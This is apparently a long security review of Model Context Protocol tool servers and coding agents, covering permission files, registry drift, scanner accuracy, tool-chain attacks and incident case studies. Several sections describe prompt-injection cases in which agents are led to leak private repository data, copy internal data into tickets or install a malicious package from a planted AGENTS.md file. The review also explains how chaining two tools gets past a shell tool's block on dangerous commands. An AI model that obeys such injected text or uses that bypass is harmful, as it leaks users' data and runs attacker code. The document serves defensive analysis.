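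A fairer measure would be the share of projects that have a file where permissions belong. In the same dataset, 415 of the 2,525 repositories that use Claude Code, or 16.4 per cent, include a settings file. Some of those files may contain no permissions, and some projects without one may restrict tools through their skills or subagents, which are specialised agents that the main agent can call. The comparison with workflows is still rough, because one figure counts repositories and the other counts files, but it suggests a gap of perhaps two to one, compared with more than sixty to one based on Madatha's figures.

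A project that declares permissions is also not necessarily safer than one that declares none. The broad grants that Kapner and colleagues counted are permission declarations, and their purpose is to stop the host from prompting for approval. If the host normally prompts, as GitHub's command-line agent does, a project with no grants may be stricter in practice than one with many.

Developers write security rules where nothing enforces them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files with the controls built into Claude Code. Under the strictest standard, which required a built-in control to cover the whole rule, only 4.4 per cent of the rules qualified. Under the loosest, about 16 per cent did.

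A rule against running `rails credentials` is one of the few that a developer could turn into a setting, because the host can block that exact command. Claude Code's permission settings can't enforce a rule against committing secrets, because they match commands and file paths and can't detect whether a file contains a secret. A team could enforce that rule with a separate secret scanner, and Yan notes that some teams may do so outside the file that contains the rule. A new colleague who reads "never commit secrets" in that file can't tell whether a scanner enforces it.

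### What carries over to private companies

All of these studies cover public repositories, and private companies keep some of their most important settings elsewhere. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a team shares its rules through a settings file in the repository, but a developer's personal overrides and saved approvals go into a second file that is not committed. Settings that apply to all of a developer's projects are in the home directory, and a company can impose managed settings. For GitHub Copilot, Galster and colleagues found that teams configure tool servers through GitHub's website, so a scan of the repository would miss that configuration.

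It is hard to guess whether repository scans make companies look more or less careful than they are. A company with strict managed settings would look careless in a scan, while another could have careful-looking repositories even though its developers have personally approved every command and added a dozen servers in their home directories.

Even a visible entry gives only partial evidence. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) describe the largest collection so far, 9,200 server entries extracted from the configuration files of public repositories. They could match only 65 per cent of the entries to a known server project, and they have not yet measured how accurate the matches are. They also warn that the entries measure "configured linkage, not runtime use". They leave other researchers to find out, among other questions, how often the entries are pinned.

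Public code is a poor basis for estimating how many companies pin their servers or limit permissions, but it is better evidence about the software they start from. A company that adopts an open-source host without an approval gate has to add its own if it wants one, for example in a proxy between the host and its servers. Its developers can also copy the same unpinned `npx` commands that others use. A quarter of the public setups that list tool servers contain unpinned packages, so a company that has never checked for them should expect to find some.

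A company can check its own configuration files fairly easily, because each of the checks behind Kapner and colleagues' main figures needs only one file at a time and their scanner is public. Finding the files is harder. Majeed and colleagues report that 85.2 per cent of host applications keep their list of servers in a file, but only 30.7 per cent of those use the name `mcp.json`, and 23.5 per cent of all the applications keep some or all of the list in a database. A search for `mcp.json` alone would miss most of the files, and a search limited to repositories would miss those in developers' home directories.

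## How published tool servers change after review

A configuration line without a version number causes trouble only if publishers change their servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often they do, using every entry in the official MCP Registry in August 2026. The registry then listed 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records, all less than a year old.

The registry can hold a description, the packages to install and any remote addresses for each version of a server. Kraishan compared successive published versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Of these, 51.1 per cent had changes in at least one of those fields. In 40.6 per cent, at least one change was silent drift, meaning the server's name and identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed.

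| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Most silent drift is less alarming than it sounds. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as silent drift, whether the change corrects a typo or describes a new purpose. About nine in ten of the servers with silent drift had rewritten a description.

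The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks "most are surely routine migrations". This is a judgement, since the census contacted none of the servers, but it is plausible. The registry ties each name to a verified account or domain, so a hostile move would need a dishonest publisher or a stolen account. But a takeover would look the same as a migration in the registry's records, and the protocol doesn't notify users of either. A host application that saved the server's address at installation would keep calling the old address, while one that looks the name up again would use the new one.

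### What a single review misses

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and three-quarters changed within a week. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day.

The census doesn't show how likely a server is to change in the months after a team approves it, which is what the team needs to know. It seems to measure time from when the publisher first lists the server, not from when somebody installs it, so its figure probably reflects publishers tidying up new listings. A team that installs a server six months after launch has missed those early changes.

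The census misses some changes because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. A publisher can rewrite every tool, and the server still counts as unchanged if its description, package name and address stay the same. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents cope with changing servers, compared the tools in the first and latest versions of the servers it covers. Publishers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1 per cent. A review of the first versions would therefore be out of date for more than half of the tools.

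Most of these changes are probably benign too, but even a benign change can need new approval. For example, if a team approved a tool to read files and an update lets it delete them, the team has not approved the deletion option.

A pinned package stays as the reviewer saw it until the team updates it, but a remote server can change between two calls. The team will only notice if it compares the new tool definitions with the ones it approved.

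*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, found that rechecking only the servers that have changed before misses some of the descriptions that need another look. A team might choose this approach because constantly rechecking every server takes a lot of work, but a server that hasn't changed before can still change later.

### How many alerts are real

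Kraishan also scanned the source code of the 14,353 servers whose code was available on GitHub. The scanner searches the text of the code for 31 patterns and never runs a server. It flagged at least one issue in 15.2 per cent of the servers and at least one severe issue in 11.1 per cent.

Scanners of this kind raise many false alarms, so a single rater checked 42 findings from each of the seven classes of weakness that the scanner had found. Multiplying the share of servers flagged by the scanner's precision, which is the share of checked findings that were real, gives a corrected estimate. For exposure without authentication, where a server accepts connections without checking who is calling, the scanner flagged 9.57 per cent of servers and 30 of the 42 findings were real, so the corrected estimate is 9.57 × 30/42, or about 6.8 per cent.

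| Weakness | Servers flagged | Real findings out of 42 | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure without authentication | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
| Unchecked outbound requests | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad access | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |

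The correction matters most for command injection, where an attacker inserts a command into one that the server runs. Pattern matching can find code that runs commands, but it doesn't show whether an attacker's text reaches that code. Only seven of the 42 findings were real, a precision of 0.17.

Someone who reads 100 such alerts should expect about 17 real problems and 83 false alarms, though the sample was small and the number of real problems could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 31. At 15 minutes per alert, reading them all takes 25 hours, with about 21 of those spent on false alarms. There is also a 40 per cent chance that the first five alerts are all false, and a busy developer may well have stopped reading by then.

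Even a "real" finding here is only a weakness that the rater recognised in the code. Nobody tested whether an attacker could exploit it.

The scanner also misses problems. The rater checked 120 files that it had passed and found a real problem in two of them. Kraishan treats this 1.7 per cent miss rate as small and describes the corrected figures as lower bounds. But the scanner passed more than 240,000 files, so if the 120 were typical, it missed problems in about 4,000. Both misses the rater found were token passthrough, in which a server forwards its caller's credential to another service. The scanner flagged only 98 servers for that, so the true rate could be several times the corrected estimate, although two cases are very weak evidence.

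Other scanners give very different results. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, assembled 64,611 servers and found that existing scanners called 96.89 per cent of them risky. When they checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real, and the scanners often disagreed with each other. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8 per cent of the live, internet-facing servers it audited had no OAuth. This is compatible with Kraishan's 6.83 per cent, because a server without OAuth may check its callers another way, such as with an API key, and many servers in the registry run only on the user's own machine. The reported share of "vulnerable" servers is hard to interpret without knowing what the scanner looked for and how often it was right.

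It also matters whether anyone uses the servers, because a rate among listed servers could be quite far from the rate among servers that teams run. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), researchers tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers distributed through npm. Only 48.8 per cent completed the opening exchange with a host, and 37.5 per cent never started. The median server in Kraishan's census has one star on GitHub.

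### Stars, maintenance and drift as warning signs

Star counts and last-update dates are weak indicators of a server's safety, though a developer choosing between two servers will probably look at both. In Kraishan's data, the correlation between stars and the number of findings is 0.008, effectively zero. Severe findings were most common in the second-lowest tenth of servers by popularity (18.6 per cent) and least common in the top tenth (7.5 per cent), with no steady trend in between.

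Among servers of similar size and age, popularity helps somewhat. A server with 1,000 stars has about one-fifth the odds of a severe finding compared with an otherwise identical server with no stars. But popular servers tend to have more code, which leads to more findings, partly because the scanner has more text to match. Someone looking only at star counts can't separate these two effects.

Recent maintenance made no reliable difference, perhaps because nearly all the projects in the registry had been updated recently. The median project had received new code 16 days before the census. Maintenance might become a better guide once more of these projects have been abandoned. For now, the use of SSE, a deprecated way of connecting to remote servers, is a stronger warning sign. Of the 308 servers that still declared it, 44.2 per cent had a severe finding.

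Silent drift is a warning sign too. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions and scanned code, those with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a severe finding compared with stable servers. The difference in shares is smaller than the odds ratio suggests. If 7 per cent of stable servers had a severe finding, for example, about 18 per cent of drifting servers would have one.

This is a correlation, and rewriting a description doesn't itself open a security hole. Kraishan suggests that drift and security flaws both come from careless development. That may be right, but the odds ratio doesn't adjust for a server's size, age or number of versions. A large, busy project has more chances to change its listing and more code for the scanner to flag. A server with a remote address has one more thing that can drift, and is more likely to need the network code that accounts for most severe findings.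 A reviewer can reasonably treat drift as an easily checked reason to look closer, but its absence is poor evidence that a server is safe.

### The 5.5 per cent figure for tool poisoning

Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. Yet articles about MCP security often repeat the claim that about 5 per cent of servers are poisoned. The figure comes from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied 1,899 servers and reported in its abstract that 5.5 per cent "exhibit MCP-specific tool poisoning".

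The 5.5 per cent rests on far fewer servers than that:

1. Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 servers in March 2025 and dropped those with fewer than ten stars, which left 583.
2. Running `mcp-scan`, Invariant Labs' scanner for tool poisoning, meant installing each server with its credentials, so they drew a random sample of 83.
3. The scanner worked on 60 of these at first, and on 73 after its developers fixed a fault.
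4. It flagged 5.5 per cent of the 73, which is four servers.

Hasan and colleagues chose their sample size for a margin of error of ten percentage points, which is larger than the rate they found. Even if all four alerts were correct, four out of 73 is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 13 per cent. They describe no manual check of the four, and in their results section they call them "potential" tool poisoning, a word missing from the abstract. Given the precision of other scanners, some or all of the four may be false alarms.

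The abstract's other security figure, that 7.2 per cent of servers contain general vulnerabilities, is better supported, as it comes from 42 servers out of 583. The most common problem was a password or key left in the code. The 7.2 per cent isn't corrected for false alarms either, so its closeness to Kraishan's corrected rate of 7.6 per cent for severe weaknesses is probably a coincidence.

Kraishan's scan detected no poisoned tool definitions, and the paper puts the upper limit on the poisoning rate at 0.027 per cent, based on all 14,353 servers. But the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. On that smaller base, the upper limit is about 0.09 per cent. With no detections to check, the rater also couldn't measure how accurately the scanner detects poisoning.

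The two studies looked at different servers, 17 months apart, with different scanners. Kraishan's patterns match overt instructions, such as an order to hide an action from the user, and would miss disguised ones. `mcp-scan` reads the definitions that a running server sends. Even so, if 5.5 per cent of the repositories with recovered definitions contained overt poisoning, there would have been more than 200 of them, and Kraishan's scanner found none. Overt tool poisoning in published code is almost certainly rare, and the evidence does not support using 5.5 per cent as the rate for MCP servers in general.

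Rare attacks can still do a lot of damage, and a scan of published code would miss some of them. A remote server could switch to a poisoned description after approval, like the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration, without changing the code in its public repository.

### Chains of tools

Scanners that examine one tool at a time also miss attacks that combine several. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with two tools. One runs shell commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as deleting files. The other writes text to a file. An attacker who can get the agent to call both tools can use the second to write a blocked command into a script and the first to run the script. This works because the first tool checks only the command it receives, not the script's contents.

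Conventional program analysis, which follows calls from one function to another, can't connect the two tools because neither tool's code refers to the other. Zha and colleagues therefore built a scanner that uses a language model to work out what each tool takes in and can affect. For every pair of tools on a server, the model then judges whether one could feed the other. Fixed rules discard chains that don't run from untrusted input to a harmful action.

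They ran it on 10,121 servers collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31 per cent) involved chains of tools. The reports are unconfirmed, and the 31 per cent is a share of reports, not of servers.

The stronger evidence comes from a sample of 100 servers, for which analysts tried to reproduce every report on an isolated machine. They confirmed 19 of the 20 reported chains. When they ran only the last tool in each confirmed chain, from the same starting state, all 19 attacks failed, so the harm depended on the combination of tools. Three existing scanners reported no chains on the same servers. One of them, the widely used Semgrep, was right in 27 of its 141 reports on single tools, a precision of 0.19, which is close to Kraishan's figure for command injection.

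The 19 chains came from nine of the 100 servers, which is the closest figure in the study to a prevalence rate. It may not hold for large servers, because those with 50 or more tools account for 31 per cent of all the chain reports but none of the 20 reports that the analysts tested.

One confirmed chain involved a server that controls a web browser. The agent opens an attacker's page, clicks its file-selection button and uploads a sensitive file from the user's machine. Each action is normal for a browser tool, so a reviewer who checked them separately could reasonably have approved all three. The developer of a widely used server with this flaw first told the researchers it was out of scope, but changed how the server handles uploads about two weeks later.

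Zha and colleagues studied only chains within a single server, but many teams connect several servers. *MCP Poses Security Risks* describes a security company's estimate that 9 per cent of individual servers are high-risk, but that two combined have a 36 per cent chance of being vulnerable, and three a 52 per cent chance. If the servers didn't interact, the chance for two would be only about 17 per cent. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from a risk model, which its author tested by attacking some real setups. Scanning a registry can't produce better figures, because the combinations exist only in each team's own configuration.

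## Incidents and the controls that failed

Scans of published servers mostly find weaknesses that nobody has exploited. Incident reports are much rarer, but they help to explain which controls would have prevented harm. The best-documented cases fall into four types:

- A malicious server, such as the `postmark-mcp` package (September 2025) or a copy of a server for Oura health rings that carried malware (February 2026).
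- A flaw in a legitimate server, as at the software company Asana (June 2025) and the German web host Mittwald (November 2026).
- A legitimate server misused through prompt injection, which researchers have demonstrated with GitHub's and Atlassian's servers.
- Altered local configuration, such as an instruction file planted on a company's computer (October 2026).

The type of incident matters because a control that stops one type often doesn't stop another. For example, checking the publisher would have exposed `postmark-mcp`, but it wouldn't have prevented the Asana incident, because that server came from Asana itself.

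### Malicious servers

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software, such as password resets and invoices. In September 2025 an independent developer published a package named `postmark-mcp` on npm, which let AI agents send email through the service. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, contained one extra line of code that blind-copied the developer on every email.

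The security company Koi, whose software looks for changes in how packages behave, found the line. It published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, followed the next day. Koi claims its software caught the change as soon as it appeared, which would mean users waited about eight days for a public warning.

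Users ran this server on their own machines, so nobody else could switch it off. The developer did not reply when Koi got in touch, but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but existing copies kept working. Anyone with the malicious version had to remove it and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

The missing control was a check on the publisher. Postmark states that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, so a team that looked for the package in Postmark's documentation, or asked the company, could have rejected all sixteen versions. Looking into the developer's reputation would have been less useful because, according to Koi, he was a software engineer who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

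Pinning would have protected a team that had already installed an earlier version, at least until its next update, but not a team that first installed the package after 17 September, because that team would have pinned the malicious version.

Koi also argues that no traditional security tool would have flagged the change. This may be true of code scanners, but Koi itself advises users to search their email logs for blind copies to the developer's domain, so the evidence was in an ordinary log. A company could have set an alert for an unfamiliar outside address that suddenly receives a copy of every email.

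Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how criminals copied an open-source server that lets AI assistants read sleep and health data from Oura rings. About three months before the report, clean copies appeared on GitHub under several accounts that Straiker believes are fake. About a month later, a new account published a version with malware and listed the other accounts as contributors. The criminals then submitted the infected version to registries, including MCP Market, where it appeared alongside genuine servers.

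The source code matched the original. The malware was in an extra file in the release archive that users downloaded, so even a careful review of the source code would have found nothing wrong. A reviewer would have had to compare the archive with the source to find the malware, or build the server from the reviewed source to avoid it.

The contributor list left out the original author, which was a good reason to go back to the original project and install that instead. Straiker treats the omission as proof of a coordinated operation, but that seems too strong, since people also copy open-source code carelessly.

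The malware collected saved browser passwords, session cookies, SSH keys, API credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. The server needed access only to Oura data, but limiting its token would have made no difference because the malware ran under the developer's own account and could take whatever that account could read. Running the server in a container without access to the developer's files would have limited the damage. After an infection, the team would have to replace every credential on the machine, including those unrelated to the server.

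### Flaws in legitimate servers

Asana, which makes project management software, released its own remote tool server on 1 May 2025. The security company UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, reports that a bug in the server, apparently present from the start, could show one organisation's projects, teams and tasks to users at another. The bug could expose only data within the permissions of the user who had connected to the server.

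Asana found the bug on 4 June, after 34 days, and took the server offline to fix it. It notified customers 12 days later, on 16 June. Customers could ask for logs of their users' activity, and Asana asked them to delete any data that was not theirs. It also required customers to reconnect to the repaired server manually, so that no connection would resume without their knowledge.

Asana's separation between customers failed, and Asana should have tested it before launch. No customer could have found the bug by reading the server's tool definitions, and even a thorough review of Asana as a supplier would probably have approved the server.

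Customers had some control over the consequences. A team that had connected the server through an account with access to two projects risked exposing less data than one that had used an administrator's account. The request to delete other companies' data was harder to comply with, because an agent might already have copied that data into a summary or a document. Asana's logs could show what the server had returned, but the customer needed its own audit log to see what the agent did with it next.

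At Mittwald, an attacker found the flaw before the company did. Mittwald ran a server through which customers' AI assistants could manage their websites in mStudio, its control panel. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) draws on the company's statements for the timeline:

- On 21 October 2026 the attacker first tested the flaw. Over the next few days the attacker set up test accounts and behaved much like a normal customer.
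- On 27 October the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw within minutes.
- On 4 November Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour, locked the attacker's first account and switched off the server.
- On 5 November it disabled mStudio logins and SSH access, and blocked projects with traces of the attack.
- On 7 November it restored access and published an account of the breach. By then it had found 56 compromised customer projects.

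The attacker had read session tokens, which a service issues after login to keep the user logged in. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) explains that a stolen session token bypasses both the password and any second factor, because the service already checked them when it issued the token. Each token gave access to every project its owner could access. Many of Mittwald's customers are web agencies, so a single token could expose the websites of several clients.

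Two controls were too weak. The tokens had far more access than a single task would need, and Mittwald's monitoring took eight days to detect their misuse. The misuse was hard to detect because the attacker was using valid tokens and had hidden the preparations among ordinary customer activity.

Mittwald's response was better. It identified the server as the way in and switched it off on the day it noticed the attack, then revoked all the tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. Because revoking tokens doesn't undo what an attacker has already done with them, Mittwald told customers who had used the server since 27 October to assume a compromise, look for SSH users they hadn't created and replace any passwords stored in their projects. An agency could follow this advice quickly only if it knew which employees had connected an assistant.

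Attackers returned early on 12 November through a flaw in Mittwald's website, and the company shut down customer access again for about a day. On 13 November the tool server was still offline, and Mittwald had not yet explained the original flaw. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that it was unclear whether that flaw lay in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library. A flaw in the library could also affect other companies' servers.

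Mittwald believes that the attacker used AI, because the logs show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. Martin points out that conventional scripts are also faster than people, and that the company gave no other evidence. The same controls were weak whether or not the attacker used AI.

Customers can't inspect or repair the code of a flawed remote server, but they can limit what their tokens give access to and prepare to disconnect quickly. KIberblick recommends checking whether a provider lets customers restrict a token to individual projects or to read-only access.

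### Legitimate servers misused through prompt injection

Prompt injection works even if the server is genuine and has no bugs. In May 2025 Invariant Labs showed how a malicious issue in a public repository could make an agent leak private data through GitHub's own tool server. AuthZed, a company that sells authorisation software, says the agent copied data from private repositories, including salary information, into a public pull request. It blames the combination of a token with broad permissions and text from strangers. The case was a demonstration, although AuthZed includes it in a timeline of breaches, and no company is known to have lost data this way.

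Willison (2025) describes a similar proof of concept, in which researchers at the security company Cato targeted Atlassian's server. An outsider submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee uses an AI tool to handle the ticket, the model follows the instructions with the employee's permissions. It can then copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

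In both demonstrations, the useful controls are those that limit what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. A review would have rightly approved both servers, and pinning would not have helped either. In the GitHub demonstration, a token limited to the public repository would have left the agent with no private data to leak. In the Atlassian one, the employee might need access to internal data to answer the ticket, so it would be more practical to require the employee's approval before the agent writes to the ticket, though this would work only if the employee read the whole reply.

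Researchers keep finding new variants. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes one, found by Tenet Security, that could trick coding agents into running an attacker's code.

None of these three demonstrated attacks has a confirmed victim. Criminals may have easier methods, such as publishing a malicious package. But a successful attack would also be unusually hard to notice, because every call would go to an approved server with an employee's valid credentials and appear under the employee's name. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using the method.

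### A planted instruction file

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an attack found on a customer's computer. A coding agent had tried to install `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious, following an instruction in an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder. Coding agents read instruction files from the folder where they start, and this agent had started in Downloads.

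*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran. The confirmed facts are therefore that a malicious file was on the computer and that an agent tried to follow it. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) goes further, saying the file tricked OpenAI's Codex "into installing malware".

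Nobody knows how the AGENTS.md file got into the Downloads folder. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) relays the company's explanation that a website can save a file there with any name and content, without the user clicking anything. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code. These tests make the explanation plausible but don't show that a website planted this file. KIberblick also notes that the company sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

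A list of approved tool servers would not have helped, because the agent didn't need a tool server to install the package. The missing control was over the files that configure the agent. Many teams review changes to the instruction files in their repositories because those changes go through pull requests, but nobody reviews the files in a Downloads folder. A team can prevent agents from starting there, or have them load instruction files only from folders it controls.

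An approval gate might have helped too, although a developer could easily have approved a package with such an ordinary name. Blocking packages that public databases list as malicious would have been more reliable in this case.

The damage could have lasted longer if instructions in the file had led the agent to add a hostile tool server to its own settings. The server would have stayed connected in later sessions, possibly in every project on the machine, even after somebody deleted the file. A team that finds such a file should therefore compare the agent's settings with an approved copy before closing the incident.

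### Who noticed, and how they estimated the impact

The five reported incidents differ widely in how long they lasted and in how much anyone knows about the harm:

| Case | Time until discovery | Who noticed | Reported impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | Up to 8 days | Koi | About 300 organisations |
| Asana | 34 days | Asana | About 1,000 customers |
| Oura copy | About two months | Straiker | "Thousands" of developers and users exposed |
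| Mittwald | 8 days | Mittwald | 56 customer projects |
| Planted instruction file | Unknown | Forever Security | One agent, stopped in time |

No customer's security team raised the alarm in any of these cases. The company that ran the server noticed in two cases, and a company that sells detection software noticed in the other three. UpGuard, which compares six MCP incidents, argues that ordinary monitoring would not have caught them. It seems more likely that few customers were looking, since Mittwald's monitoring did catch its attacker, although late, and email logs would have revealed the `postmark-mcp` copies.

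Koi admits that its figure of 300 organisations for `postmark-mcp` is a guess. It started with 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20 per cent were in active use and counted each of those as an organisation. It also assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Nothing in the calculation supports the 20 per cent, and an assumption of 2 per cent would have given 30 organisations.

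The download figure is also unreliable. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* counts 1,643 downloads in total and dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If the package was available for less than two weeks, it can't have had 1,500 downloads every week, and developers can't have trusted it in their work for months, as Koi's account suggests they did. Some downloads were of the clean versions, and automated mirrors and security scanners usually account for some downloads of any new package. The number of affected organisations could be a handful or a few hundred, and neither Koi nor Postmark names one.

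TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 customers were affected. This figure has a firmer basis than the previous one but measures something different. It probably counts every customer who had tried the server, since Asana notified all customers with a user on it. Their data was potentially exposed, but UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data.

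Straiker doesn't explain how it arrived at "thousands" or say how many machines were infected. Its malware analysis is detailed and convincing, but it can only show what the malware would steal from someone who ran it.

Mittwald's count of 56 projects is the best of these figures because it comes from a forensic examination. But it includes only projects in which the attacker left traces, and an attacker who only read files with a valid token may have left very few. The public doesn't know what the attacker took from the 56 projects, but Mittwald is telling affected customers individually whether the attacker retrieved files, databases or mailboxes.

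Some of the largest numbers in reports about MCP security relate to flaws that researchers found and that no attacker is known to have used. SC Media's *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* describes a flaw in a hosting service that could have let an attacker into the servers hosted there. The security company GitGuardian found the flaw, and the service fixed it. UpGuard reports that `mcp-remote`, a program that connects hosts to remote servers, had more than 437,000 downloads when researchers disclosed a critical flaw in it. An attack required the user to connect to a malicious server, so the number of downloads is a poor measure of the number of victims.

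### What case reports cannot show

An incident becomes a case report only if somebody notices it, works out that a tool server or an agent was involved, and decides to publish. Affected organizations often don't take the last step. On Friday 20 March 2026, UpGuard found an MCP server that exposed a private equity firm's sensitive data to anyone on the internet. UpGuard's *Shared Context* describes how the company notified the firm, found the data still accessible on Monday, and emailed two employees at personal addresses. The data became inaccessible later that day. The firm never replied or disclosed the incident, which is public only because UpGuard happened to find the server and wrote about it.

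The second step can fail too. A developer who installed the copied Oura server might discover months later that someone had used their cloud credentials, but blame a phishing email.

Case reports can't give a rate of incidents, because nobody knows how many occurred or has a good count of the teams using tool servers. Five well-described cases in 18 months would be consistent with either a rare problem that gets a lot of publicity or a common one that people hardly ever notice.

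Decoy systems record attacks without relying on a victim to report them. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoys set up by the security company Wiz recorded attacks on MCP servers and on LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to language models. The attackers tried to steal credentials, run commands and mine cryptocurrency, and some used prompt injection. This shows that attackers are looking for exposed servers, but not how often they succeed against real companies. A decoy on the open internet is also a poor stand-in for a server on a developer's laptop.

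Published cases also overrepresent malicious packages. Any security company can download and examine a malicious package, so researchers can report one without finding a victim. Prompt injection through an approved server leaves evidence only in the affected company's records. If that company doesn't log its tool calls and their results, it will probably never learn of the attack. A team that prioritized by counting published incidents would spend too much on malicious packages and too little on attacks that its own logs would miss.

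## Why security processes lag behind adoption

Use of MCP has grown very quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits, a fourfold increase during 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated builds download the same package repeatedly, but few security teams can have grown nearly that fast.

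Some teams have controls that others lack, and the speed of adoption alone doesn't explain the difference. The more specific causes should be considered separately because they call for different remedies. For example, a better scanner won't help a company whose reviewers never hear about new servers.

### The protocol leaves security to implementers

One possible explanation is that developers of hosts and servers mostly build what the MCP specification requires, which includes few security controls, and the teams that install the software seldom add the missing controls.

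At launch in November 2024, the core specification didn't cover authentication or authorisation at all. Hosts and servers could negotiate their own methods, according to Model Context Protocol (2024). This was less careless than it sounds, because users at first simply ran local servers on their own machines, as AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* recalls, and a server with one local user has no remote callers to check. Four revisions followed:

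- In March 2025 the project added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1, listed in Model Context Protocol (2025). It was optional. It encouraged hosts to register with unfamiliar servers automatically because, according to Model Context Protocol (2025), manual registration "would create friction for users".
- In June 2025 the rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) tied each token to one server. A server had to reject tokens issued for any other service, and could not forward the tokens it received.
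- In November 2025 hosts gained a way to request permissions step by step instead of all at once. Model Context Protocol (2025) also recommended that a host identify itself through a document at a web address.
- In July 2026 the project deprecated the automatic registration method from 2025 in favour of those documents. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), hosts must also keep credentials from different authorisation servers apart. An authorisation server is the service that signs the user in and issues tokens.

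The July revision also added a check against an attack that MCP hosts are unusually exposed to because one host often connects to many servers. A malicious authorisation server could trick the host into sending it a login code issued by a legitimate one. The host must now record the expected issuer before the login starts and compare it with the issuer named in the reply before sending the code anywhere. If the reply names no issuer, the host may still proceed unless the authorisation server has advertised that it always includes one. A later version is expected to close this gap (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

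These rules apply only to software that supports authorisation. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), this support is still optional, and local servers should take credentials from the developer's environment instead of following its authorisation framework.

The July revision of Model Context Protocol makes several of the remaining duties mandatory for servers, but only recommends those that fall to hosts. Other duties lie outside the protocol. According to the project's *Security Policy*, whoever deploys a local server with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation. The project's interest group on authorisation treats the login of a host's own users as the host's concern, and Model Context Protocol lists it as out of scope.

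| Duty | Who has it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs | Server | Required |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Host | Recommended |
| Show the user the inputs before a call | Host | Recommended |
| Log tool use for audit | Host | Recommended |
| Authenticate the host's users | Host | Outside the protocol |
| Isolate a local server from the rest of the machine | Whoever deploys it | Outside the protocol |

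The specification includes binding security requirements, but they are loose. It requires a server to have "proper" access controls, yet the framework the server would use to identify callers is optional. An individual's draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, overstates the problem by claiming that the specification has no binding security requirements.

The July revision of MCP deprecated the protocol's own logging feature and points developers of remote servers to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It also standardized the names of the fields that let a team trace a tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. Teams get no records unless they set up collection themselves, but those that do can get better records than before.

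Kale's argument that the revision shifts work onto developers is strongest on the removal of sessions. A server that has to store data between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier, which the model passes back each time. Kale warns that an attacker who reads or plants such an identifier through prompt injection holds a valid credential. This is true if the server doesn't authenticate callers or check whether they may use that identifier. The specification recommends checking on every call but doesn't require it.

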